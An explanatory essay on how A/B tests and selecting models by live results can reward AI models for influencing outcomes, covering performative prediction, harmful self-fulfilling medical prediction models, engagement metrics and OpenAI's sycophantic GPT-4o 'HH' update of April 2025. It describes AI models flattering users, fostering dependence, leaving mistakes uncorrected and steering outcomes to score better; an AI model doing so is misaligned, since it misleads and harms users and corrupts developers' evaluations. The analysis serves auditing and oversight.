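# How A/B tests and model selection on live results can reward AI models for influencing outcomes

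## How a model can be rewarded for its influence without a gradient

Companies that run AI products usually produce many versions of a model, compare them, and release the one that does best. They often do part of the comparison in an A/B test, which randomly assigns real users, or cases such as loan applications, to different versions and compares the results. But a model that forecasts, recommends or advises can change the results that decide its score. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) points out that if a video site's model predicts that a visitor will like a clip, and the site therefore displays the clip prominently, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it. The model gets credit for a good prediction, even though the visitor may have watched partly because of the placement.

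A version can therefore win by predicting or helping better, or by changing what happens. The second is possible even if nobody trained it to do that, and understanding how requires distinguishing between training a model and choosing which version to keep.

### Training and choosing

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training sets. At each training step, a program runs the model on some examples, measures how bad the outputs are with a number called the loss, and shifts the weights slightly so that the loss falls. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and two checkpoints from the same run can behave differently. Developers can also leave the weights alone and rewrite the prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. A "candidate" is any model, checkpoint or prompt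 that developers compare with others when choosing what to deploy.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses two terms from research on algorithms that learn how to learn. The inner loop is the training that adjusts a model's weights. The outer loop selects which learners to keep, based on the results of their inner loops. The paper's outer loop is an algorithm, but a product team that picks a checkpoint after reviewing test results does the same job.

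*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes one such outer loop at Microsoft in detail. The model suggests edits while a programmer types. By the later stages of the project, the team was testing a checkpoint every 100 training steps on 19 cases based on earlier failures. Promising checkpoints went on to four larger offline benchmarks (tests on stored examples, with no live user), then to colleagues who tried them in their own work, and finally to A/B tests. The team split a small random fraction of the users of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, equally between the candidate and the version then in service, mostly for a week or two. Its measures included how many suggestions each user accepted or dismissed, how many accepted characters were still there five minutes later, and what share of users accepted a suggestion on at least two different days. The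 first of the project's two models took 188 training runs and 14 candidates in A/B tests. The second, which was trained from the winning checkpoint of the first phase, took 35 runs and 10 candidates.

Other teams run these tests differently. In *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026), a study of a tool that generates screen designs from prompts, the developers sorted users into 1,000 buckets by a scrambled ID and assigned 100 buckets to each candidate. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns as the measures in its small tests of ChatGPT models. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 did well on such a test shortly before OpenAI withdrew it for flattering users. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes a system that automates part of the work. It reads the results of finished A/B tests, discounts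 each change in a metric by how uncertain it is, files it in a tree of past experiments, and recommends the settings to try next.

### What the gradient leaves out

For each weight, the gradient gives how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. Training uses the gradient to adjust the weights and lower the loss. The computer calculates the gradient using a formula that links the weights to the model's output and the output to the loss. This formula does not include how the world reacts to the output.

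A bank might train a model on old loans, using records that describe each applicant and state whether that person defaulted. Training calculates how the training loss on a record would change if the predicted risk moved from, say, 20% to 30%. This calculation has no term for the effect of a prediction on its own outcome, because the outcome happened years ago and no prediction can change it. Once the bank uses the model, a prediction can affect its outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a high-risk prediction that can lead to a higher interest rate, which can then cause the default.

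Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, wrote the missing term down. Let θ stand for the model's weights, z for one case, ℓ(z; θ) for the loss on that case, and p(z; θ) for the probability of meeting that case when the model θ is in use. The slope of the average loss is then, by the product rule,

∫ ∇ℓ(z; θ) p(z; θ) dz + ∫ ℓ(z; θ) ∇p(z; θ) dz

The left-hand integral measures how changing the model would improve its fit to fixed data, while the right-hand integral measures how the change would affect the data themselves. Ordinary training computes only the left-hand integral, and so does repeated retraining on fresh data, because each round treats the latest data as fixed. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (Hamaguchi, Hikima et al., 2026) illustrates the omission with a seller who sets profit margins. If sales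 stayed at yesterday's level, a higher margin would always mean more profit, so the left-hand integral alone points towards raising prices, even though this reduces sales.

Researchers can estimate the right-hand integral in small problems. The basic method of Hamaguchi and colleagues deploys two slightly altered copies of the model for every weight and measures how the data shift. Each training step therefore needs six extra deployments for a model with three weights and two billion for a model with a billion weights, which rules the method out for a language model.

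Training a model on records, the inner loop, generally cannot reward it for its influence. Reinforcement learning on live results can, because an output can earn reward through its consequences. The outer loop, which selects models by their live results, can also reward influence, and it doesn't need a gradient to do so.

### Two ways to score a candidate

Performative prediction, a field that Juan Perdomo and colleagues founded in 2020, studies predictions that affect what they predict. Its central quantity is the performative risk. Write D(θ) for the data that arise when the model θ is in use. Then

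PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ)

This quantity is the model's average loss on the outcomes that occur after it is deployed and people react to it. The definition also covers metrics unrelated to accuracy, such as profit or the share of users who return, because putting a minus sign in front of either turns it into a loss.

Offline evaluation measures something else. It takes data that arose while an earlier model, φ, was in service, and computes the candidate's loss on those: Risk(θ, D(φ)). Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect the two quantities with an identity:

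PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

They call reducing the term before the bracket "learning", because the model performs better in the world as it is, and reducing the bracket "steering", because the model moves the world to where its loss is lower. An offline comparison runs every candidate on the same stored data, so steering cannot affect the ranking. In an A/B test with separate arms, each candidate serves its own users, who react to it. The average loss in each arm therefore estimates that candidate's performative risk, including the effect of steering, at least for reactions that appear during the test and stay within the arm.

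A small example shows how far the rankings can diverge. Izzo and colleagues consider a model with a single weight θ between −1 and 1 and a loss of θ times z. Choose the constants in their example so that z averages θ + 1 once θ is in use, and compare two candidates, remembering that lower is better:

| Candidate | Loss on data gathered under θ = −1 | Loss on data gathered under θ = −0.5 | Live loss, each on its own data |
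|---|---|---|---|
| θ = −1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| θ = −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The candidates θ = −1 and θ = −0.5 tie on data collected under θ = −1, and θ = −1 looks better on data collected under θ = −0.5. Gradient descent with regular retraining therefore settles at θ = −1. A live test picks θ = −0.5 instead, and the person running it needs only one number per arm, not a theory of how z responds to θ.

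Hardt and Mendler-Dünner class methods of this kind as derivative-free optimisation, which means trying variants, seeing which score better and moving in that direction. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, compare the situation to a bandit problem, in which a gambler finds the best slot machine by playing them. They add that, unlike the gambler, a deployer can inspect the whole of D(θ) and not just the payout. This matters to an auditor because a team that records only the winning score discards the evidence of how the candidate won.

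Offline and live rankings seem to have been only loosely related in the Copilot project. Across the 20 candidates that completed an A/B test, none of the correlations that the team reports between offline scores and live metrics was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This is weak evidence about steering, because most of the correlations rest on eight to ten experiments and a benchmark can fail to predict how users will respond for many ordinary reasons. It does suggest that the live tests resolved questions that the offline tests had not.

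### When selection reinforces influence

The biologist Richard Lewontin held that natural selection needs variation among individuals, differences in survival and reproduction linked to that variation, and inheritance. *Evolutionary Pressures*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, argues that AI development probably meets the same conditions. The conditions also apply to outcome influence, which is the change a model's output causes in an outcome or in a user's behaviour. Selection reinforces this influence when candidate models differ in it, the difference raises a candidate's measured score, and developers keep the winner or build on it.

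Selection can reward influence only if the candidates differ in how much they influence outcomes. Two prompts that vary only in how they format dates differ almost not at all in this respect. Larger differences can arise as a side effect of other aims. The team training the second Copilot model wanted more complete suggestions, and the average insertion grew from 38 characters to 59. Longer suggestions plausibly shape more of the programmer's final code, though nobody designed them to increase influence.

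The difference must also raise the score. Copilot's stated task is to predict the programmer's next edit. A candidate can get more acceptances by guessing the edit the programmer had in mind, or by offering something passable that the programmer takes instead. Both count equally as accepted suggestions, so the counts can't rule out that Copilot's candidates won in the second way, though there is no sign that they did. With a different metric, selection can favor models with less influence. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe school districts that predict which pupils will fail to graduate so that staff can help them. The better the help works, the more of those predictions turn out wrong, so selecting for live accuracy would penalize the useful model.

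Finally, the winning model has to stay in use or shape later models. In *SAGE* (2026), which describes testing search models on a live service, the winning variant is then shown to most members. Copilot's developers went further and trained the next model from the last winner's weights, so the next round started with whatever had helped that model win. If a team returned to the same base model and the same recipe each time, the effects of each round of selection would last only as long as that release.

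Selection favours influence less when candidates must meet set criteria and can be rejected for faults found in testing than when the top scorer automatically wins. The Copilot team, for example, wanted its intended improvement without a statistically significant decline in other metrics, and it held candidates back when internal testers found faults that the live metrics had missed.

Model selection can reward a model for influencing people even if the model has no goal of doing so. Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive is present whenever some behaviour would improve performance, and hidden when the learner behaves as if the incentive were absent. For example, if some users are harder to predict than others, a recommender would score better if those users left, but an algorithm trained without information about its effect on who stays will not learn to drive them away. An outer loop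 that compares recommenders after users have joined or left does include that effect in the comparison. In their experiments, adding an outer loop called population-based training could lead learners to act on such an incentive, even though the performance metric was unchanged.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, generalizes the argument to any computation inside a model, whether or not it amounts to a goal. A computation gains influence over the model's behaviour if it leads to behaviour that gets it selected. The essay counts developers' deployment decisions as selection on top of training. It also stresses that these decisions can make deployment safer, since a developer who tests for bad behaviour can reject a model that training had rewarded for it. To do this, the developer needs a signal for the behaviour. A developer who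 sees only that one arm of a test scored higher can favour influence without intending to or ever finding out.

The mechanism requires very little to start, but its effect could be weak or strong. Each decision to release a candidate model is a single yes or no, whereas a training run adjusts every weight over hundreds or thousands of steps. But release decisions can depend on effects on the world that ordinary training never measures, and a team may keep making them for years. The practical question for anyone who runs or audits such a process is how much it increases a model's influence on outcomes, compared with training the model directly on the same metric.

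## Choosing by accuracy, and why self-fulfilling predictions win

The obvious way to choose between forecasting models on live results is to wait for the outcomes and keep the model whose predictions were most accurate. A model can improve its accuracy by pushing events towards its own predictions, even though accuracy seems hard to game because it depends on events rather than users' opinions. A short calculation shows how much a model can gain this way.

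Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. When a model predicts a probability p for events whose true chance is q, its average score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

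The term (p − q)² is the penalty for misjudging the chance, and q(1 − q) comes from the uncertainty of the event. No forecaster can avoid the second term while the chance stays at q, but it shrinks as q approaches 0 or 1.

Suppose two models forecast whether crowdfunding campaigns will reach their targets, and each campaign has a 60% chance. Model A predicts 60% and changes nothing. Model B predicts 90%. Backers who believe B give money because they like to join a likely success, and this raises the chance to 90%.

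| Model | Score on past campaigns | Live score, each model in its own arm |
|---|---|---|
| A, predicts 60% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B, predicts 90% | 0.33 | 0.09 |

On past campaigns, B overstates the chance by 30 percentage points, which adds 0.09 to the unavoidable 0.24, for a total of 0.33. In a live test, B's prediction comes true, so the penalty disappears and the unavoidable part falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which reverses the ranking of the two models. These live scores are the models' performative risks, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner would call all of B's improvement, from 0.33 to 0.09, steering.

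B can win without making its forecast fully true. With p fixed at 0.9, the formula reduces to 0.81 − 0.8q, so B beats A's score of 0.24 if it raises the chance from 60% to anything above 71.25%. At 75%, B scores 0.21 and still wins, although it overstates the chance by 15 points and A's forecasts are exactly right. If B had its full effect on some campaigns and none on the others, it would need to affect just over 37.5% of them to win.

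For a fixed prediction p and an event with chance q, the score is p² + q(1 − 2p). Any rise in the event's chance improves the score if the prediction is above 50%, and any fall improves it if the prediction is below 50%. A model that predicts 10% and scares off backers until the chance really is 10% also scores 0.09. Raising the chance by one percentage point improves the score by 0.008 for a 90% prediction but by only 0.002 for a 60% one, so a live comparison favours confident predictions that people act on.

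In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) write the probability of an outcome as p*(x, ŷ), a function of both the case x and the prediction ŷ made about it. They call this dependence outcome performativity. Many predictions lack it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) gives four conditions that a prediction must meet to fulfil itself. People must find it credible, someone must use it, the subject's situation must be sensitive to that use, and the predicted outcome must come about as a result. A rain forecast is credible and people use it, but their use of it does not affect whether it rains. A forecast that a patient will die can meet all four conditions.

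### A medical model that harms patients and scores well

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, studied models that predict a patient's outcome and that doctors then use to decide whom to treat. Their main example is hypothetical. A hospital gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer, and experts advise it to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. The hospital decides to keep the therapy for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and since patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, it stops treating them.

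However, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helped while still giving it to patients it did not help. Patients with fast-growing tumours now die even sooner, which makes the model better at distinguishing patients who survive from those who die.

The paper measures this ability with the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. When a model makes only two different predictions, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show in the paper's preprint. Here, sensitivity is the share of survivors who had received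 the better prediction, and specificity is the share of deceased patients who had received the worse one.

In a hypothetical example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours, and 50 of them survive six months whether or not they receive radiotherapy. Another 100 have fast-growing tumours, and 40 of them survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 without it.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
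| Everyone treated | 50/90 = 0.56 | 60/110 = 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Only slow-growing tumours treated | 50/70 = 0.71 | 80/130 = 0.62 | 0.66 |

Twenty more patients die, and the AUC rises by 0.11. The Brier score also improves, from 0.245 to 0.225, even if the model still predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% now survive. In a live test against another model that ranks patients identically but doesn't affect their treatment, a developer would choose the harmful model on either score.

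The paper defines "self-fulfilling" and "harmful" more narrowly than everyday usage does. A model, together with the threshold at which doctors treat, is self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before. It is harmful if some group of patients does worse under the new treatment policy than under the old one. AUC measures how well the model ranks patients, not whether any single prediction comes true. A model can be self-fulfilling by this definition even if it helps patients or changes nothing.

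The main theorem proves that some models are both self-fulfilling and harmful. It assumes that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, that they now treat only some patients, and that the mix of patients stays the same. The setting has one treatment and patients who differ in one yes-or-no feature. Doctors treat exactly those patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above the threshold.

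A supporting result shows why the AUC misleads. If the treatment raises the chance of the predicted outcome in both groups, and every outcome remains possible in each group, the model is always self-fulfilling, however well or badly it ranked patients in the old data. For example, a model might predict survival, with treatment going to the group with the better predicted survival. If nobody was treated before, using the model improves that group's survival. If everybody was treated before, the other group now loses treatment and its survival falls. The gap between the groups widens in both cases, so the AUC rises whether the model has helped patients or harmed them.

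Anyone who knows the old policy, and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad, can still work out what a change in AUC means. The paper lists the cases:

| Predicted outcome, and who gets treatment | Old policy | If the AUC rose, the model was | If the AUC fell, the model was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (survival); patients with good prospects | Treat everyone | harmful | beneficial |
| Good (survival); patients with good prospects | Treat no one | beneficial | harmful |
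| Bad (heart attack); patients at high risk | Treat everyone | beneficial | harmful |
| Bad (heart attack); patients at high risk | Treat no one | harmful | beneficial |

A rise in AUC is a bad sign in two rows of the table and a good sign in the other two. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table for judging whether a past deployment did harm. For new models, they want a randomised trial that compares patients' outcomes.

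To see whether the problem needs extreme conditions, the researchers calculated AUCs and outcomes across a grid of assumed treatment effects, without patient data. According to the preprint, treatment multiplies or divides the odds of the outcome by at most 2.5, before any extra effect in one of the groups. The main results include only settings in which the treatment helps on average, since regulators would rarely approve any other. Harmful self-fulfilling models still appeared, even where the treatment worked about equally well in both groups, and the AUC rose by more than 0.1 in some settings. The simulation shows that ordinary treatment effects are enough to cause the problem, but because the researchers chose the grid, it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in hospitals.

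### Warnings that look wrong because they worked

Selecting for accuracy can also remove a helpful model, such as the one that school districts use to find pupils at risk of not graduating. How far a model's score falls when it helps depends on the metric. For example, a hospital model might correctly predict a 30% risk of a dangerous complication for one group of patients and 10% for another group of the same size, which gives an AUC of 0.66. If staff act on the warnings and cut the high risk to 10%, 20 in every 100 high-risk patients avoid the complication. But both groups now have the same rate, so the AUC drops to 0.50, which is no better than chance. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such a model "beneficial self-defeating" and warn that a team watching only its performance might withdraw it.

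On the same ward, the Brier score improves from 0.15 to 0.11, because predictions below 50% score better as the event becomes rarer. If the model had predicted a 60% risk and staff had cut it to 20%, the Brier score for those patients would have worsened from 0.24 to 0.32. Selection by AUC penalises effective high-risk warnings whatever the predicted risk, whereas selection by Brier score penalises them only when the predicted risk is above 50%.

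*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, including van Amsterdam, 2025) describes how this would happen in a hospital. A model warns that a patient with sepsis will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians give fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays stable, and the evaluation counts the warning as a false alarm.

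Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated how treatment prompted by alarms affects the measured performance of a published model that uses hospital records. When the model raised an alarm about an untreated patient, the simulation added treatment with one probability and removed the bad outcome with another. The AUC fell substantially as both probabilities approached 1, even though the model's predictions did not change. In a further simulation, extra treatment for 16 patients in 100 caused an error of about 65% in the measured positive predictive value (the share of alarms followed by a bad outcome). The negative predictive value (the share of patients without an alarm who stay well) was unaffected, because the simulated model changed care only through its alarms.

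*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) shows that forecasts can also defeat themselves, using the example of a navigation app whose forecast of a traffic jam sends drivers elsewhere, so the jam never forms. The paper's mathematical results concern how well a model's performance on a test group carries over to everyone else. In the worst case, the test group fulfils the predictions while the wider population defeats them. A candidate model that won its test through self-fulfilling predictions could therefore lose its advantage on release. The results are upper limits on the error and do not indicate how often this happens.

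People can select against useful warnings even without a formal comparison. Fybish and Susnjak point out that users may lose trust in a model when its accurate predictions fail to materialise, and that decision-makers may have to choose between accurate forecasts and better outcomes. Official guidance offers little protection against this because, according to van Amsterdam and colleagues, the monitoring that the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency have in mind for medical AI focuses on predictive performance.

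### What calibration reveals

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that 40% of the patients it gives a 40% chance of an outcome have that outcome. Checking calibration can reveal influence that the AUC hides. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but after deployment only 20% survive, which shows that something changed.

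van Amsterdam and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Suppose a model is well calibrated on the old data, and doctors then use it to treat some patients and not others. It stays well calibrated only if, for each group, either the treatment did not change or the change in treatment had no effect. The reasoning is short. Good calibration beforehand means that each group's outcome rate equalled its prediction. Good calibration afterwards means that the rate still equals the same prediction, so the rate has not moved. In this setting, a model that keeps its calibration has changed no outcomes, and the authors conclude that it was no use for deciding on treatment.

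The theorem requires both checks. Model B in the crowdfunding example is perfectly calibrated in live use, since 90% of its campaigns succeed, so only the past data reveal its influence. Poor calibration after deployment does not show whether the influence was good or bad. The radiotherapy model fails this check because patients died, while the sepsis warning fails it because patients recovered.

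Retraining can hide the change. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients whose chance of survival a model puts at 10% or more. The model predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, who goes without ECMO and dies. Developers later retrain the model on records with many such deaths, and it then predicts 0% for such patients. From then on, its predictions can match outcomes both before and after each update, because the earlier data already include the harm. An auditor who checks calibration on old data needs to know which model was guiding treatment when the hospital collected the data.

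*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) proposes a partial solution, which is to give less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced and to look for cases in which doctors treated a patient despite a poor forecast. This leaves less data to learn from and requires records of who saw the forecast and what they did in response.

### How far the results carry over to real models

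Real models use many features, doctors depart from thresholds, and hospitals rarely go from treating everyone to treating a selected few. Van Amsterdam and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not yet cover these conditions. The calibration theorem is especially vulnerable to them because its proof assumes that each prediction applies to a single group of patients. If two kinds of patient share a 40% prediction, one could do better and the other worse while the average stays at 40%.

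Using the table of cases also requires the same model's AUC from before and after deployment, which hospitals often lack. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis* (2023), a review of models in use, found that most groups had not evaluated their model on the same metrics before and after. Only one study reported an AUC from live use, which was 0.95, similar to the earlier figures. Under the theory above, the model could have changed few outcomes, or its effects could have cancelled out.

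A live score can change for reasons other than the model's influence on outcomes. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems after deployment in one large healthcare organisation. Calibration drifted in all four, often before the AUC changed, and the decline was more closely associated with missing or late data than with changes in the patients. A team that attributed every drop in score to prevented harm would keep some models that no longer worked well.

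A candidate model can also affect which outcomes are observed. For example, a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that retraining only on accepted cases can lead to a model as far as possible from the right one, even when predictions don't influence anyone. The missing outcomes would also distort a comparison between candidates, because a model that accepts only easy cases would be tested only on those cases.

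The closest evidence from real patients concerns the prognoses of doctors, not AI models, for people in a coma after cardiac arrest. Doctors often withdraw life support when they expect no recovery, and the death that follows appears to prove them right. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked 38 experts to review 1,431 patients who had died after such a withdrawal or from organ failure or another arrest. In 63.8% of cases, at least one expert thought that with continued support the patient would have had at least a 1% chance of waking and leaving hospital alive. All the reviewing experts thought so in 15.9% of cases, and all put the chance at 5% or more in only about 5% of cases. The experts knew that the patients had died, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Going by their answers, some prognoses could have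 been self-fulfilling, but mostly for patients whose chances were small anyway.

*Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. Single warning signs could mislead, since 5 of the 29 tested patients who later recovered well had lacked pupil and corneal reflexes in the first week. But nobody with two or more bad signs within 14 days had a good outcome a year later, so the combined signs evidently predict well without help from early withdrawal. With at most 33 good recoveries, though, finding no errors is still compatible with a true error rate of about 9%. Clinicians also saw the test results, so the researchers do not rule out self-fulfilment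 entirely.

Influence also improves a score less when the outcome is already close to certain. For a patient with a true 2% chance of recovery, a correct forecast has an expected Brier score of about 0.02, where 0 is perfect, so influence could improve it by at most that much. At a 40% chance, influence could improve the score by up to 0.24. Selecting for accuracy therefore favors influence most when the outcome is uncertain, which is also when people have most reason to consult a forecast.

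## Choosing by engagement, and what the GPT-4o update showed

A forecasting model gains from influence only if people act on its forecasts and their actions affect the event. A chatbot chosen by engagement, meaning how much people use it, can influence the outcome more directly, because the outcome is the behaviour of the users it talks to. A common engagement metric, for example, is the share of users who return the next day.

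Engagement also can't be checked as accuracy can, by comparing a model's live score with its score on old cases, because old chat logs record only whether people returned after talking to an earlier model. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's identity, the return rate on old data is therefore the same for every candidate, and the whole difference between candidates in a live test counts as steering, including any gain from being more useful. Unless it won by luck, the winner must have influenced its users, so an auditor needs to find out how.

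Suppose each arm of a test has 10,000 users, and 4,000 return the next day in one arm and 4,200 in the other. The return rate would be the same whether the extra 200 came back with another task after getting good help with a tax form, because they got half an answer and needed the rest, or because they enjoyed the model's praise.

A better answer can even lower engagement, if it settles in one visit what would have taken three. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that less time in the product often means it worked, and that the company cares more about whether users get what they came for than about time spent or clicks. But the company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign that they find the product useful. They might also return out of habit or dependence.

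### Ways to bring users back without helping them

The best-studied behaviour that this kind of selection might reward is sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them regardless of the facts. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers. The increase was the same whether they judged hypothetical exchanges or talked to the model themselves, and no trait that the researchers checked significantly changed the effect. A live comparison based on ratings would therefore tend to favour the more sycophantic of two otherwise equal models, but ratings don't measure whether users come back.

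Evidence on emotional attachment is more mixed. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written with the MIT Media Lab, combines an analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions with a four-week randomised trial of nearly 1,000 people. People who used the chatbot longer each day had worse outcomes, but this was a correlation, and people who were already struggling may have used it more. In the trial, a more engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than a neutral voice or text. Emotional conversations were rare overall and common only among a small group of heavy users.

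Several other behaviours could plausibly raise return rates without helping anyone, though the evidence for most of them is thin:

| Behaviour | Why users might return | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with users and leaving their mistakes uncorrected | Corrections can annoy people | Higher ratings in experiments; an effect on return is plausible |
| Adding a new question after a complete answer | The conversation keeps going | OpenAI staff noticed a similar eagerness in one GPT-4o version; its effect on return is conjecture |
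| Encouraging emotional attachment | Leaving feels like losing a friend | Some users are clearly attached; selection for it in live tests is conjecture |
| Guessing instead of admitting ignorance | Users do not go to a competitor for the answer | Conjecture |
| Recommending a paid upgrade when a competitor offers the feature free | Users stay and subscribe | Conjecture |
| Choosing the company's own models when building a user's app | More of the user's work depends on the company | Conjecture |
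| Teaching less in each session | Learners need more sessions | Conjecture |

Like Copilot's longer suggestions, these behaviours can be side effects of changes made for other reasons, and they may affect only a few people. If 1% of users went from three days a week to seven and everyone else's use stayed the same, the share of users active on an average day would rise by about 0.6 percentage points. A test with 100,000 users in each arm could detect that rise, but a developer who looked only at the average could not tell it from a slight benefit to everybody.

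### How the version called HH reached everyone

The best-documented case of a live test favouring a flattering model is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI described its review process in a post-mortem a week after the launch. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, added details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

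OpenAI's engineers first created many versions of GPT-4o, using slightly different training recipes meant to improve science, coding and traits that are harder to define, such as intuition. They kept the handful that scored highest on offline evaluations of intelligence and safety. None of OpenAI's launch checks tested for sycophancy, though its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

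Some of ChatGPT's users then tried the remaining candidates in an A/B test. Four employees told the Times that the standout was a version known internally as HH. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. By that month, return rates had become an important measure for the product team.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also gave HH a "vibe check". A member of the team told the Times that HH had felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. The team opened a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss the problem. In OpenAI's milder account, some expert testers found the behaviour slightly off, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly check for sycophancy, and some testers worried more about tone and style.

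The company had to decide whether subjective objections were enough to hold back a model with good evaluations and a good A/B result. It launched the model, citing positive signals from users who had tried it. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day.

Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night the company changed the model's prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

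The A/B test may have measured users' preferences correctly despite the complaints. People who post about a chatbot are not a random sample of its users, and many others may have enjoyed HH as much as the people in the test did. Even so, the test may have been a poor guide to whether the model was good for users.

OpenAI rolled back to GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included GG. They report that the company did not go back further because it did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Some of the sycophancy therefore came before HH's A/B test, and OpenAI kept a trait that might have counted against GG to keep its better qualities.

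### What training caused and what the test caused

OpenAI traces the sycophancy to training. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give answers. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory of past conversations made the effect worse in some cases. OpenAI called this an early assessment and noted that each change had looked beneficial on its own. The Times similarly concluded from its interviews that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

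The A/B test happened after this training and changed no weights. OpenAI says it decided to launch the update because of users' positive signals in the test. The candidate might not have been unusually flattering without the new reward, and the testers' objections might have stopped its launch if the A/B test had not gone well.

It is less clear whether the test also picked the most flattering candidate. If all the finalists had trained on the thumbs data with the same weight, they may have been about equally sycophantic, and HH could have won for unrelated reasons. If they differed, HH may have won because it flattered users more. Neither account describes how the losing candidates behaved, how many users took part, how long the test ran or how much HH raised daily return. Without these details, nobody outside the company can calculate how much sycophancy the selection added beyond training.

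The measures in the test also support different conclusions. A thumbs-up, or a choice between two answers, shows that a person liked the answer, but not that it changed what they believe or do. Daily return does measure behaviour. Because an A/B test assigns users at random, a difference in return between groups that is too large to be chance must come from the models, so HH probably did change how often people used ChatGPT. But the engineers had also been trying to make the candidates better at science and coding, and people may have returned for that. Neither account reports whether HH changed users' opinions, or whether their habits lasted after the rollback.

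Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. These reports do not settle the matter because the cases were not specific to HH, which was in general use for only a few days.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if users tire of flattery, but not if they grow attached to it, because attachment can also raise long-term satisfaction and keep users coming back. HH had, after all, done well on daily return as well as on immediate preference.

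OpenAI later changed its launch rules so that problems with behaviour could block a release despite good A/B results. But pressure to increase usage continued. In October 2025, after the less flattering GPT-5 had become the default model, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. The accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

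### When users campaigned to keep a model

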